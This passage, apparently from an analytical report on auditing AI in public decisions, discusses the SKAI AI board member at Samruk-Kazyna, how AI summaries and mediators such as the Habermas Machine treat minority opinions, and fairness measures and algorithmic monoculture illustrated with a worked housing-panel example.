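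The official accounts of the first meeting describe what SKAI presented. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) dates the meeting to 17 October, and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives the fullest account. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers over the first nine months had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also predicted that full-year purchases would be well above plan.

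An outsider can confirm that the 75% is correct, but the contract numbers look odd. The account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024. The 2024 figures show fewer contracts than producers, which is possible only if some contracts covered several producers. The cause could be SKAI, its data or whoever wrote the account. A sceptical director should question these figures, but the account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

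Even a full list of votes would give only a rough dissent rate at first. The board considered 79 issues in 21 meetings in 2025, so SKAI's six meetings probably covered about 23. If SKAI had voted with the majority on all of them, its long-run dissent rate could still plausibly be as high as 12%. An outsider would also need to know the directors' positions before they received SKAI's advice.

There is some reason to expect SKAI to agree with the board. According to the Prime Minister's account, the fund trained SKAI on all the board's documents since 2008. A system that learns from a board's past decisions may reproduce its habits, as the housing AI may have done with its panel's mistakes. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses the name SKAI for a wider set of AI assistants, including ones for procurement, finance and investment. If these assistants help prepare board proposals, the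 board's SKAI may be less likely to notice their mistakes than a system with a different design.

SKAI's vote could rarely have decided the outcome. The board decides by simple majority, and no more than six people took part in any of its meetings in SKAI's first three months. When all six voted, SKAI could change the result only if they split three to three. Its analysis could have had much more influence than its vote if it persuaded directors before they voted.

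It is also unclear in what sense SKAI is independent. The fund's announcement calls it an independent member, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, only four of them as independent, and all four are human. SKAI runs on a supercomputer developed by Kazakhtelecom, a company the fund owns. An independent director is supposed to be able to challenge management, and it is hard to establish that a system can do this when it depends on the fund for its data and its computer.

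Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that someone must upload the papers, set up SKAI's participation in meetings and sign any absentee ballot on its behalf. This matters because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee meetings. Without a log that connects SKAI's output to the signed ballot, an outsider can't verify that the vote was SKAI's.

Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, adds that Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their duties. The fund has cited a separate law under which its shareholder elects the board, but Ospanov replies that this law doesn't change who is eligible. Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful, according to Birchall. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to seek written assurances of compensation in case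 a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

SKAI nevertheless remained on the board in 2026. The section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* in a draft listing document for Kazakhstan's national railway describes it as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" to improve transparency and decision-making. Attendance can't show whether a pilot worked, so the pilot should have some other measure that can. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month. His criticism covered problems that long predate SKAI, so it isn't evidence that the pilot failed.

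## Whether minority opinions survive AI summaries and group statements

An AI that summarises a public consultation can affect the decision through what it leaves out, even though it makes no recommendation that anyone could override. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes this problem in US rulemaking, where agencies invite comments on a proposed rule and the comments become part of the evidence that must support the final rule. A summary affects which concerns officials notice and what they believe the record contains. It can leave out a concern that only a few people raised even if every sentence in it is accurate.

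### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of contributors whose opinion the summary captures. An auditor should calculate it separately for the minority and the majority, then compare the two.

Suppose the housing authority asks 200 tenants about a plan to give overcrowded families more priority, and an AI writes a one-page summary of their comments. Independent readers check each comment against the summary and count an opinion as captured if the summary includes the tenant's position and the main reason for it.

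| Group | Tenants | Opinions captured | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (supports the plan) | 160 | 136 | 85% |
| Minority (opposes the plan) | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Everyone | 200 | 158 | 79% |

The overall figure of 79% obscures a gap of 30 percentage points. The summary covers the 22 opponents who worried that disabled applicants would wait longer. It leaves out the other 18, who said the authority's records of who is overcrowded are unreliable. If they are right, their objection matters far more than their number suggests.

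The result depends on what counts as capturing an opinion. If stating the position alone were enough, "some tenants disagreed" would give the minority 100% coverage. As with a board's briefing papers, the auditor also needs a human summary of the same length for comparison. If that summary had a gap of 20 points, the AI's gap of 30 would be 10 points worse.

### How the Habermas Machine treats minorities

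A mediator has more scope than a summariser because it writes a statement for the whole group to endorse. With Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, about five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model turns the paragraphs into candidate statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a simulated election based on those predictions selects a winner. The members see several statements produced this way, rank them and write critiques of the top one. The system then drafts revised statements based on the critiques, and the members vote again.

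Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, who had some training and were promised a bonus. Outside raters thought the AI captured the majority's perspective better, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the AI and the human mediators.

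To measure how much weight a statement gave each side, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers, and placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. If the majority's opinions average +1 on this line and the minority's average −1, a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 sits at 0.42 (0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 1).

Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave them a proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03), which would move the statement in the example from 0.42 to 0.28. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority that the revised statement then reflects.

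People's opinions nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. But some minority positions gained a lot of support. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

Several of the system's creators reassessed it two years later in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They repeat the finding that revised statements tend to over-weight minorities, but call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, not just a mixture of the original opinions. They also point out that the system could fail a minority before anyone votes, because its predictions may be less accurate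 for people who write in non-standard English and the original design had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse.

In large groups, seeking wide endorsement might also produce short, bland statements. The reassessment suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the text at every stage, but a point that only one resident raised would have to survive all three rounds. If each round kept 80% of such points, about half would reach the final statement.

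Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the minority's influence in the 2024 study is only an average across groups. A weight of 0.36 could mean that every group gave its minority about that weight, or that half the groups gave theirs 0.72 and the others ignored theirs. The system's voting rule does little to protect minorities from being ignored, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else.

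Their alternative gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the members all prefer at least 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win. In simulations with AI-generated preferences, the Habermas Machine's voting rule could choose statements that fell well short of this standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly came closer to it, unless they were poorly matched to the population.

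### What happens in larger consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports worse results for general-purpose language models that summarise many opinions at once. For the DeliberationBank dataset, the researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions. They also collected 4,500 judgments, in which people wrote their own opinion and then rated how well an AI summary represented it, among other qualities. They trained a scoring model on these judgments and used it to grade summaries by 18 language models.

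To compare minority and majority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes life. One point on the original five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on this scale, so the gaps are up to about two-thirds of a rating point for tariffs and about one-sixth for AI. The larger gap is slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores (0.622 and 0.550).

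The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual reasoning. Those opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gap.

The software and the survey question identified groups that overlapped by less than 10%. One person who wasn't sure whether tariffs would help felt part of a minority, although many others had said much the same. Another, who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, did not feel unusual. An auditor who looks for only one kind of minority could miss the other.

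Several differences may explain why the Habermas Machine did better. In a group of five, the minority is one or two people, and a statement of about 126 words has room for their views, whereas the DeliberationBank summaries had to cover 1,000 opinions. DeepMind had also trained its system on people's ratings of group statements, and members could criticise the first draft. The critiques can't fully explain the result, because even the first drafts gave minorities proportional weight.

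The two studies also measured different things. A statement can accurately reflect the balance of support and opposition but leave out all of the minority's reasons, for example by saying that tenants support the housing plan "with reservations". Running both systems on the same opinions and scoring them in the same way would show how much of the difference is real. The 18 models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also more than a year old. But even Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue for AI-supported deliberation in *Position*, accept that AI summaries often under-represent minority views.

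### Using AI to check the summaries

Checking coverage by hand takes a lot of reading, so an auditor may want to use another AI. In the DeliberationBank tests, general-purpose models' ratings never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers' own scoring model reached about 0.48, which is still rough. The minority gap is based on that model's scores, so if the model rates unusual opinions too low, part of the gap is measurement error. The comparison with random groups would not reveal this error.

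An unreliable AI judge can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose an AI checks the housing summary and marks 20% of the captured opinions as missing and 20% of the missing opinions as captured. It would report coverage of 71% for the majority and 53% for the minority, a gap of 18 points when the true gap is 30. The auditor could correct for this by having people check a random sample from each group to estimate how often the AI is wrong.

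*When Models Disagree* proposes a more modest use of AI, in which several models interpret the same comments and their disagreements show where an interpretation needs closer examination. The study applied this to 1,260 comments on what shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Since models often make the same errors, the auditor should also check some of the comments they agree on.

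### Simulated groups and false consensus

Some researchers use AI agents in place of people, for example to predict how a group would decide. If the agents agree too readily, minority opinions disappear before anyone writes a summary. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 real group discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion.

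Of the 45 human groups in which every member spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The AI versions of those groups did so 85.2% of the time in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. The restriction matters because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas almost all the agents did. If silent members' last recorded answers count as final, only 24% of all the human groups agreed, which probably overstates the gap between the AI and human groups.

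The agents' agreement was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The study used one main model and one puzzle. On a subjective task, the agents agreed too little, so an auditor can't correct for this by assuming simulated groups always exaggerate consensus.

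AI agents that represent individual people can also write opinions that are too alike. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. Opinions that the agents wrote without consulting their users on the topic had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview about it. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is tentative. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting users began with the same words.

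*DOCKET* (2026) found that language models also failed to reproduce the range of concerns in public comments on proposed US rules. Sixty percent of the claims in AI-written comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Claims from personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8%. In a housing consultation, such a claim could be a tenant's account of raising three children in one room.

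### A guarantee of proportional representation

A designer can also build a minimum level of representation into the process. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this by producing a set of statements instead of a single one. With n people and k statements, each statement represents about n/k people. If a group of at least n/k people would all give the same possible statement at least a certain rating, the process must match at least one of them to a statement that he or she rates at least that highly.

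With 200 tenants and five statements, each block has 40 people, so the 40 opponents of the housing plan are just numerous enough to qualify. If they would all rate "keep the current rules" at least 6 out of 7, the process must match at least one of them to a statement that person rates 6 or higher, but it need not do so for the other 39. The 18 tenants who doubt the authority's records would qualify only if the set had at least 12 statements.

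The process builds the set one statement at a time. It looks for a statement that a block of n/k people would all rate highly, assigns it to them, and repeats with everyone who is left. A language model writes the statements and predicts people's ratings, and the proof assumes it does both perfectly. In a pilot on abortion policy, the process condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 residents to those statements. In the new sample, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and one felt less than well represented.

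In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the guarantee to models that make mistakes, though it weakens as the mistakes grow. They also limit the total length of the statements and divide the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, giving both the same space would make the group look evenly split. Measuring coverage would not reveal this, because both opinions appear. Under the proportional rule, the majority opinion gets nine-tenths of the space.

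The statements in a set can contradict each other, which makes the set useful for showing a board what tenants think. A group that needs one agreed text still has to compromise, and this guarantee doesn't protect the minority during that process.

### Tracing each clause to its sources

A tenant who reads the final statement may want to know whether her comment influenced it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to find out, which has not yet been tested. Software would split the statement into clauses and search for contributions similar in meaning to each one. Since a similarity can be a coincidence, the software would then remove a matching contribution and regenerate the statement. If the clause disappears, the contribution probably influenced it.

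One repetition isn't enough, because a language model can produce different text each time. If a clause appears in 18 of 20 versions generated with a tenant's comment, but in only 6 of 20 generated without it, the comment probably mattered. Popular points are harder to trace. Since 22 tenants mentioned disabled applicants, removing any one of their comments might change nothing, even if together they are the reason for the clause. The auditor would have to remove all 22 at once.

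The same records can show which contributions match no clause, such as the 18 comments about unreliable records. Zaghouani would also penalize candidate statements that omit important critiques, and let participants challenge clauses that misrepresent them. Each participant could normally make three challenges per round, and people from under-represented groups could make more. Someone whose opinion the statement leaves out has no clause to challenge, so participants should be able to object to omissions too.

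### Whether endorsement is the right test

The Habermas Machine searches for statements that people will endorse, and some critics doubt that this is the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people's part to writing and rating opinions. Participants may like the final text without ever having to answer one another. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces and how inclusive it is.

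People may also endorse a statement because of who they think wrote it. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in 2024. They argued that people can endorse a statement without agreeing with all of it, because it can describe the group's disagreement in a way that members accept as fair. In the 2026 reassessment, they add that people may be more open about their feelings in private, but concede that the format loses much of the trust and empathy of meeting in person.

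Some evidence suggests that mediation does more than show people what others think. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points in groups that used the Habermas Machine, but didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. This is again a measure of agreement, though, so critics who think agreement is the wrong goal have no reason to find it persuasive.

The reply shows that endorsement and disagreement are compatible, but a well-endorsed statement can still misrepresent a minority. Suppose the 160 supporters of the housing plan rate the group's statement 6 out of 7 on average, and the 40 opponents rate it 3. The overall average is 5.4, which looks like broad support. An auditor who reports the two groups separately would see that the opponents reject the statement, and could ask whether they dislike the plan or the way the statement describes their objections.

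## Group-level harm: what it covers and how it is calculated

Group-level harm appears in the pattern of outcomes for a group and may be invisible in any one case. By the standard of the blind review, 440 of the 1,000 housing applicants were eligible for a tenancy, and the panel wrongly refused 78 of them. It refused 54 of the 360 eligible applicants in group A (15%) and 24 of the 80 in group B (30%). Eligible applicants in group B were therefore twice as likely to be wrongly refused, which nobody could have learned from a single refusal letter.

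### Collective, individual and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three types by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to each other. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as living under the rule of law, so it affects even people the AI never assessed.

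The unequal errors in the housing example are a collective harm. Suppose the AI relies heavily on written tenancy agreements, which people in group B often lack because they more often rent informally. Each refusal letter cites a missing document, which sounds reasonable, even though other papers in the file prove that the applicant qualifies. The disadvantage to group B shows only when someone compares the two groups.

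Harm to an individual can grow when several institutions use the same model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If the companies reject different people, every candidate still has somewhere to work, but if they all reject the same two, those two are shut out of all three companies. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who examined the companies one at a time could not tell the cases apart.

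A panel could decide every case correctly and still cause societal harm. Its members might stop studying the housing rules because the AI's advice is nearly always right. No official could then explain the decisions or notice if the AI began to misapply the law. Smuha warns that officials who lack the knowledge to assess an AI's output become less accountable for the legality of their decisions.

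Societal harm has no standard formula, but an auditor can look for signs of it. For example, the housing panel could decide a random sample of cases unaided each year. If its error rate rose from the original 17.6% to 25%, the panel would probably be losing the ability to check its adviser. A fall in applications from a neighbourhood where need has not changed could mean that residents no longer trust the office. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes this kind of loss of trust among communities that governments subject to risk profiling.

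Individual complaints seldom reveal these patterns. People who are refused may not know that an AI contributed to the decision, or may be unable to prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Even for those who do know, challenging the decision may cost more than they lost.

### How the panel changed the gap

On the AI's advice alone, the office would have wrongly refused 66 of the 360 eligible applicants in group A (18%) and 34 of the 80 in group B (43%). The panel's overrides cut wrong refusals by 12 in group A (3% of its eligible applicants) and by 10 in group B (13%). This helped group B proportionally more and narrowed the gap between the groups' rates from 24 percentage points to 15. If the panel had refused eligible applicants in group B at the same rate as in group A, it would have made 12 wrong refusals there instead of 24.

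The other common measures also need the total number of applicants in each group. In this example, the panel granted tenancies to 372 of the 750 applicants from group A and 68 of the 250 from group B.

| Measure of the panel's decisions | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | eligible / all applicants | 360/750 = 48% | 80/250 = 32% |
| Favourable outcomes | grants / all applicants | 372/750 = 50% | 68/250 = 27% |
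| False refusal rate | eligible people refused / all eligible people | 54/360 = 15% | 24/80 = 30% |
| False grant rate | ineligible people granted / all ineligible people | 66/390 = 17% | 12/170 = 7% |
| Reliability of a grant | eligible people granted / all grants | 306/372 = 82% | 56/68 = 82% |
| Eligible share of refusals | eligible people refused / all refusals | 54/378 = 14% | 24/182 = 13% |

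The ratio of favourable outcomes is the lower grant rate divided by the higher one, here 0.55. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as a sign of adverse impact. The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require establishing who was eligible. But a panel that made no mistakes would have granted tenancies to 48% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, and would also have failed the test. A low ratio shows that outcomes are unequal, but not whether errors are the reason.

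The last two rows of the table concern calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be eligible in every group. In the stricter version, the score must also match the true rate, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are eligible. When the only possible answers are grant and refuse, calibration means that each answer is equally reliable in both groups. The panel almost exactly meets this standard, yet it refuses eligible people in group B twice as often as those in the other group.

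### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains this conflict with an equation that links the measures. In terms of the housing example, it is:

false grant rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − false refusal rate)

Here p is the share of applicants who are eligible and r is the reliability of a grant. For group A, the equation gives 0.923 × 0.216 × 0.85, or 17%. For group B, it gives 0.471 × 0.214 × 0.70, or 7%. If grants are equally reliable in both groups but the shares of eligible applicants differ, at least one of the two error rates must also differ.

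The panel could reduce group B's false refusal rate to 15% and still have 82% of its grants to B go to eligible people, but B's false grant rate would then be 9%, compared with 17% for group A. If both error rates were the same for B as for A, only 70% of the panel's grants to B would go to eligible people.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for eligible people in both groups, and the same average score for ineligible people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

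Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose eligible people score 0.80 on average in both groups. Group A's base rate is 0.48, so its ineligible members must average 0.18. Group B's base rate is 0.32, so its ineligible members must average 0.09. The difference disappears only when every eligible person scores 1 and every ineligible person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same limit applies when people assign the scores.

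Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both statements.

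In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Her equation implies that even if COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false alarm rate would have been 63% higher for black defendants.

These results do not imply that the housing panel had to wrongly refuse eligible people in group B twice as often as those in group A. To match group A's rate with equally reliable grants, the panel would have had to find 12 more eligible applicants in group B while making only about three more wrong grants. Accepting other evidence in place of a written tenancy agreement might make that possible. Simply lowering the standard for group B would probably let in more ineligible people as well.

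A panel could also close the gap by treating group A worse. If it wrongly refused 108 eligible people in A instead of 54, both groups would have a false refusal rate of 30%, and 54 more people would lose a tenancy. An auditor should therefore report each group's rate as well as the difference between them.

The base rates may be wrong too. Amnesty International objects that risk tools use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

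### Arguments for one measure over another

The case for calibration is that people who use a score need it to mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an example from criminal justice, where a tool that ignores gender may overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. They also note that very few studies of risk tools report calibration.

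Equal error rates protect people who have the same claim to a good outcome. Eligible applicants in group B did nothing to deserve a higher risk of refusal, and the reliability of the panel's grants does little to help them. Chouldechova converts a gap in error rates into a difference in average penalties by multiplying it by the penalty from one error. If a wrong refusal adds two years to the wait for a home, the panel's mistakes make eligible people in group B wait an average of 3.6 months longer than those in group A (0.15 × 24 months).

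Equal rates of favourable outcomes make most sense where law or policy aims at proportional representation. Chouldechova considers the measure suitable for employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. This measure may also be the only one available to outsiders when nobody knows the right answers.

In the housing case, the false refusal rate should come first, because a wrong refusal can leave an eligible family homeless. The false grant rate also matters if tenancies are scarce, since each wrong grant may take a home from someone who qualifies. Both rates depend on the cut-off that turns a score into a recommendation, so an auditor should measure them at the cut-off the office uses.

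Amnesty International doubts that any of these measures can make risk profiling acceptable. It calls on states to ban the practice in law enforcement, migration and social security because profiling singles people out for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they did. Equalizing error rates would not resolve that objection. The objection is weaker for the housing AI, which assesses whether applicants meet published criteria, but it would apply if the office used the AI to decide whom to investigate for fraud.

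### When every institution fails the same people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a common concern about many employers or lenders using one algorithm: an applicant whom it rates badly could be locked out of the whole market. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and propose a way to measure it:

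shared failure = share of people whom every institution fails / product of the institutions' failure rates

Suppose three housing bodies each wrongly refuse 20% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 in 1,000. If they share a model and make identical errors, all three will refuse the same 200. The measure is 1 in the first case and 25 (200 ÷ 8) in the second. It would be 0 if every applicant were accepted by at least one body.

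The ratio's highest possible value depends on the error rates. If each body wrongly refused half of all eligible applicants, the ratio could not exceed 4, even if every body refused the same 500 people in 1,000. An auditor should report the number of people refused by every body next to the ratio.

Gaps between groups also widen when several institutions assess the same people. If three bodies each had the housing panel's false refusal rates and their errors were independent within each group, all three would refuse 0.34% of eligible people in group A and 2.7% in group B, an eightfold gap compared with a twofold gap at one body.

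Toups and colleagues looked for shared failures in commercial AI services tested between 2020 and 2022. Services from Amazon, Google and Baidu classified one set of 12,000 texts as positive or negative in sentiment. Given their individual error rates, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts if their errors were independent. In fact, all three were wrong on 6.5%, about 22 times as many.

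Difficult texts may explain some of this overlap, but in another task, recognising emotions in faces, Toups and colleagues easily labelled examples that all three services had got wrong. They also found that better accuracy did little for the worst-served cases. When one service improved, only 10% of its corrections were in cases that the other two had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected.

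In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one is left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or two. When all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. With different algorithms, someone whom every employer ranks second can still end up without a job. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single ranking determines the results.

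The argument is convincing when the number of places is fixed, as it is for jobs and most tenancies, because shared errors then change who misses out but not how many people do. It does not apply to benefits that everyone who qualifies should receive. Three agencies that make the same mistakes will leave more people with nothing than three agencies that make different ones.

### Two studies of hiring

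The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. An algorithm recommended or rejected each applicant, and employers were unlikely to consider those it rejected.

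Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to examine, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Combining the data hid the problem, much as a firm that hired only men as doctors and only women as nurses could report equal hiring rates overall.

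The algorithms rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions from all four. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have rejected about 3% from all four. This estimate is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but the 10% rate also exceeded the researchers' baseline, which accounts for those differences. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

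The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how many rejections were mistakes. But they ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. So even the least successful applicant was a plausible candidate for some jobs, though perhaps not the ones they wanted.

Language models could spread the same problem across vendors. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model's preference for or against an applicant were an independent coin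 toss, about 1% of applicants would count as excluded.

The raw models excluded 5.6% of applicants. After post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, they excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which partly benefits employers. But exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The models were fairly small and saw only short profiles, so the percentages may not hold for the systems employers use.

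### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. A risk model whose inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality helped select which claims to check. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the state was still compensating families in 2026. Its progress report for the first half of that year, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), states that nearly all the full individual assessments are complete and that officials are now settling claims for additional damages.

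The compensation scheme has had serious errors of its own. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that each received €30,000 or more, which comes to at least €600 million. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for the real victims.

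Evidence that an authority harmed a group does not identify the people it harmed. The housing panel refused 182 applicants in group B, 24 of them wrongly. If the authority knew only the group's error rate and compensated everyone it had refused, 158 of the 182 payments would go to people it had refused correctly. It can compensate those 24 only because reviewers reread the files.

### Who should choose the groups

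The choice of groups can determine whether anyone finds a problem. Suppose 32 of the 80 eligible applicants in group B are single parents, and the panel wrongly refused 16 of them. The false refusal rate for single parents is 50%, while the rate for the rest of group B is 17% (8 of 48), close to group A's 15%. An auditor who compared only A and B would find a gap but might look for its cause in group B as a whole rather than in how the panel treated single parents.

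Discrimination law provides a minimum list of characteristics to check, including race, sex and age, but it may not cover single parents or people who rent informally. An auditor also cannot assume that past discrimination predicts which groups an AI will disadvantage. The models that Bone and colleagues tested tended to favour black and female applicants. The largest disparity was by age, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed.

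The deciding body and the vendor should not choose the groups alone, since both have an interest in comparisons that make the system look fair. People who are subject to the decisions often know which requirements cause trouble and for whom. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes training such people and involving them when US agencies buy AI systems and set standards for those systems, including the choice of fairness measures. The proposal is based on a US Food and Drug Administration programme that gives patients a part in overseeing drug development. It warns against consulting people without giving them any influence over the result.

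For the housing panel, a workable arrangement would be to start with the legally protected groups, let tenants' and applicants' organisations add others, and have the outside auditor publish the list before seeing any results. The auditor could still examine groups identified later, but should label those findings exploratory. Some comparisons will need information that the office doesn't hold or that privacy law restricts, so the applicants' representatives should also have a say in whether the office collects it.

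## Why systematic harm is hard to establish

The housing panel wrongly refused 30% of eligible applicants in group B and 15% of those in group A. This gap is evidence of systematic harm only if the process itself keeps producing it. Anyone who blames the AI also has to show that the panel would have treated group B better without it. The office may not have the data to answer either question.

### Harm compared with what

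Advice causes harm when it leads people to worse decisions than they would have made without it. Suppose the panel's positions before the advice, split by group, look like this.

| Who decides | Eligible people refused, group A (of 360) | Eligible people refused, group B (of 80) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 68 (19%) | 20 (25%) | 6 points |
| AI alone | 66 (18%) | 34 (43%) | 24 points |
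| Panel with the AI's advice | 54 (15%) | 24 (30%) | 15 points |

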